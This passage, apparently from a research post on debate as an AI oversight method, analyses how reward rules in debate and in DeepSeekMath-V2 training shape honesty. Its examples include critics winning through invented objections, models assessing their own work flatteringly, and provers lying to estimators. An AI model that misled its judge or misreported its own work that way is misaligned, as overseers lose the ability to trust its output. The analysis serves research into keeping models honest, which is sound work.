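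Debate would be a harder test because a critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the proposal, whereas the DeepSeek verifier earned no extra reward when a proof failed. A proof is also supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, but an argument about policy or experimental design rarely does. The prediction would fail if critics invented faults as often as before despite a reliable truth check, or if a checker no better than the judge still improved the proposals over a long run.

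### Counting a turn's score only when the result agrees

*Posterior-GRPO* uses this rule for code, where the tests make it safe. In the tank debate, an answer key would give the proposer credit for both of its true turns and give the critic nothing. The judge's verdict instead gives the critic credit and the proposer nothing.

With a verdict, the rule should still help in some debates. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a true turn is worth 1 more if its side wins:

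| Critic's turn | Proposal is wrong | Proposal is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real objection that wins | 2 | Not available |
| Invented objection that wins | 1 | 1 |
| Concession | 0 | 0 |

The critic gains by finding the real mistake when the proposal is wrong, but when the proposal is correct, the critic can win only by misleading the judge, which the rule does not prevent. A harmless quibble that wins counts here as an invented objection, because it misleads the judge about the answer. False critiques should therefore become less common when the proposal is wrong and stay about as common when it is correct. An equal fall in both cases would refute this prediction. No debate experiment has tested this rule so far.

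The rule also discourages debaters from admitting mistakes. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs and then assess them. The model's reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. The assessment's score was again the accuracy of the grade the model gave itself multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The table gives the total reward, assuming the meta-verifier gives its highest rating, and compares it with a rule that counts the assessment only when the proof is complete.

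| Proof | The model's own assessment | Actual rule | Assessment counted only for complete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Minor errors | Complete | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 | 0 |

Under the actual rule, the model always does better by assessing its proof honestly, and does best by fixing the proof first. Under the stricter rule, it gains nothing by admitting a mistake. A proposer trained with winner-only turn scores would also gain nothing by conceding a real error in its rebuttal, because it would then lose the debate and, as a result, its score for every turn.

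The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it used a large search over proofs and checks, so the result is weak evidence about how much the reward rule contributed.

### Scoring probabilities instead of arguments

In prover-estimator debate, turn scores are part of the game from the start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. The prover gets this reward in each round before the last:

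> reward in round k = r^k × a × (m − p)

The estimator loses the same amount. The estimator's probability for the current claim is p. The prover sets a to +1 if it says p is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. It also splits the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. A random draw from these probabilities decides which of the smaller claims count as true, and m is 1 if the current claim would then hold and 0 if not. The rounds count down to zero and r is less than 1, so later rounds are worth more. In the last round, a human judgement of the remaining claim replaces m.

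Suppose the estimator gives a 20 percent chance that the tank is 25 percent full. The prover says this is too low and splits the claim into two claims, that 16/64 equals 1/4 and that 1/4 equals 25 percent. With r set to 1/2, the first round counts half as much as the last.

| Estimator's probability for each smaller claim | Chance that both hold | Prover's expected reward, first round | Prover's reward, last round | Total |
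|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.5 × (0.81 − 0.20) = 0.31 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | About 0 | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the estimator contradicts its earlier answer and is penalized immediately. In the second, it stays consistent by underrating the smaller claims too, and receives a larger penalty when a person confirms that 16/64 is 1/4. Forceful language brings no reward, because no judge has to form an impression of the whole debate.

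These turn scores change the game, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a new proof for the changed game. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in their summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that an honest prover can guarantee itself some reward and that the estimator can keep a lying prover's reward close to zero. The July 2026 version of the full paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

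The guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim and ρ measures how strongly errors in the smaller claims affect the larger one. In the paper's example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, ρ is 4. With ten levels of splitting, the guarantee is then about one four-millionth of a point, while the last round alone can be worth a whole point. An honest prover may earn much more than the guarantee, but with a guarantee this small, the advantage of honesty could be hard to detect among the noise in training.

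Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a system, and theirs appears to be the closest published attempt at training debaters on turn scores. They used small Llama models on questions about long passages. Stronger models acted as the oracle, which decided whether claims were true. The estimator learned from its squared error on each smaller claim:

> penalty = (truth − probability)²

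The truth is 1 or 0, so a probability of 0.5 always receives a penalty of 0.25. The prover was trained with GRPO, with rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for breaking problems down in ways that led to correct answers.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In the main run, with 1 billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and its penalty kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were mostly unrelated to the larger ones, and the estimator answered close to 50 percent every time.

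Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, and conclude that a lack of scale isn't the whole explanation. Their evidence is too weak to separate these two explanations. The largest model trained for only 120 iterations, the debates were shallow, and the oracle's answers were noisy. The prover also hardly changed, so the results don't reveal which strategies the rewards would eventually teach. The experiment does show that accurate-looking scores for every claim aren't enough when the debaters can't yet write sensible claims.

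Guan and Hou propose training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, before the prover learns against it. If a capable prover still scored higher by lying to the estimator, the problem would lie in the scoring rule or its assumptions. If the prover became more honest, that would be the first evidence from training that turn scores can reward honesty without relying on a judge's opinion of the whole debate.
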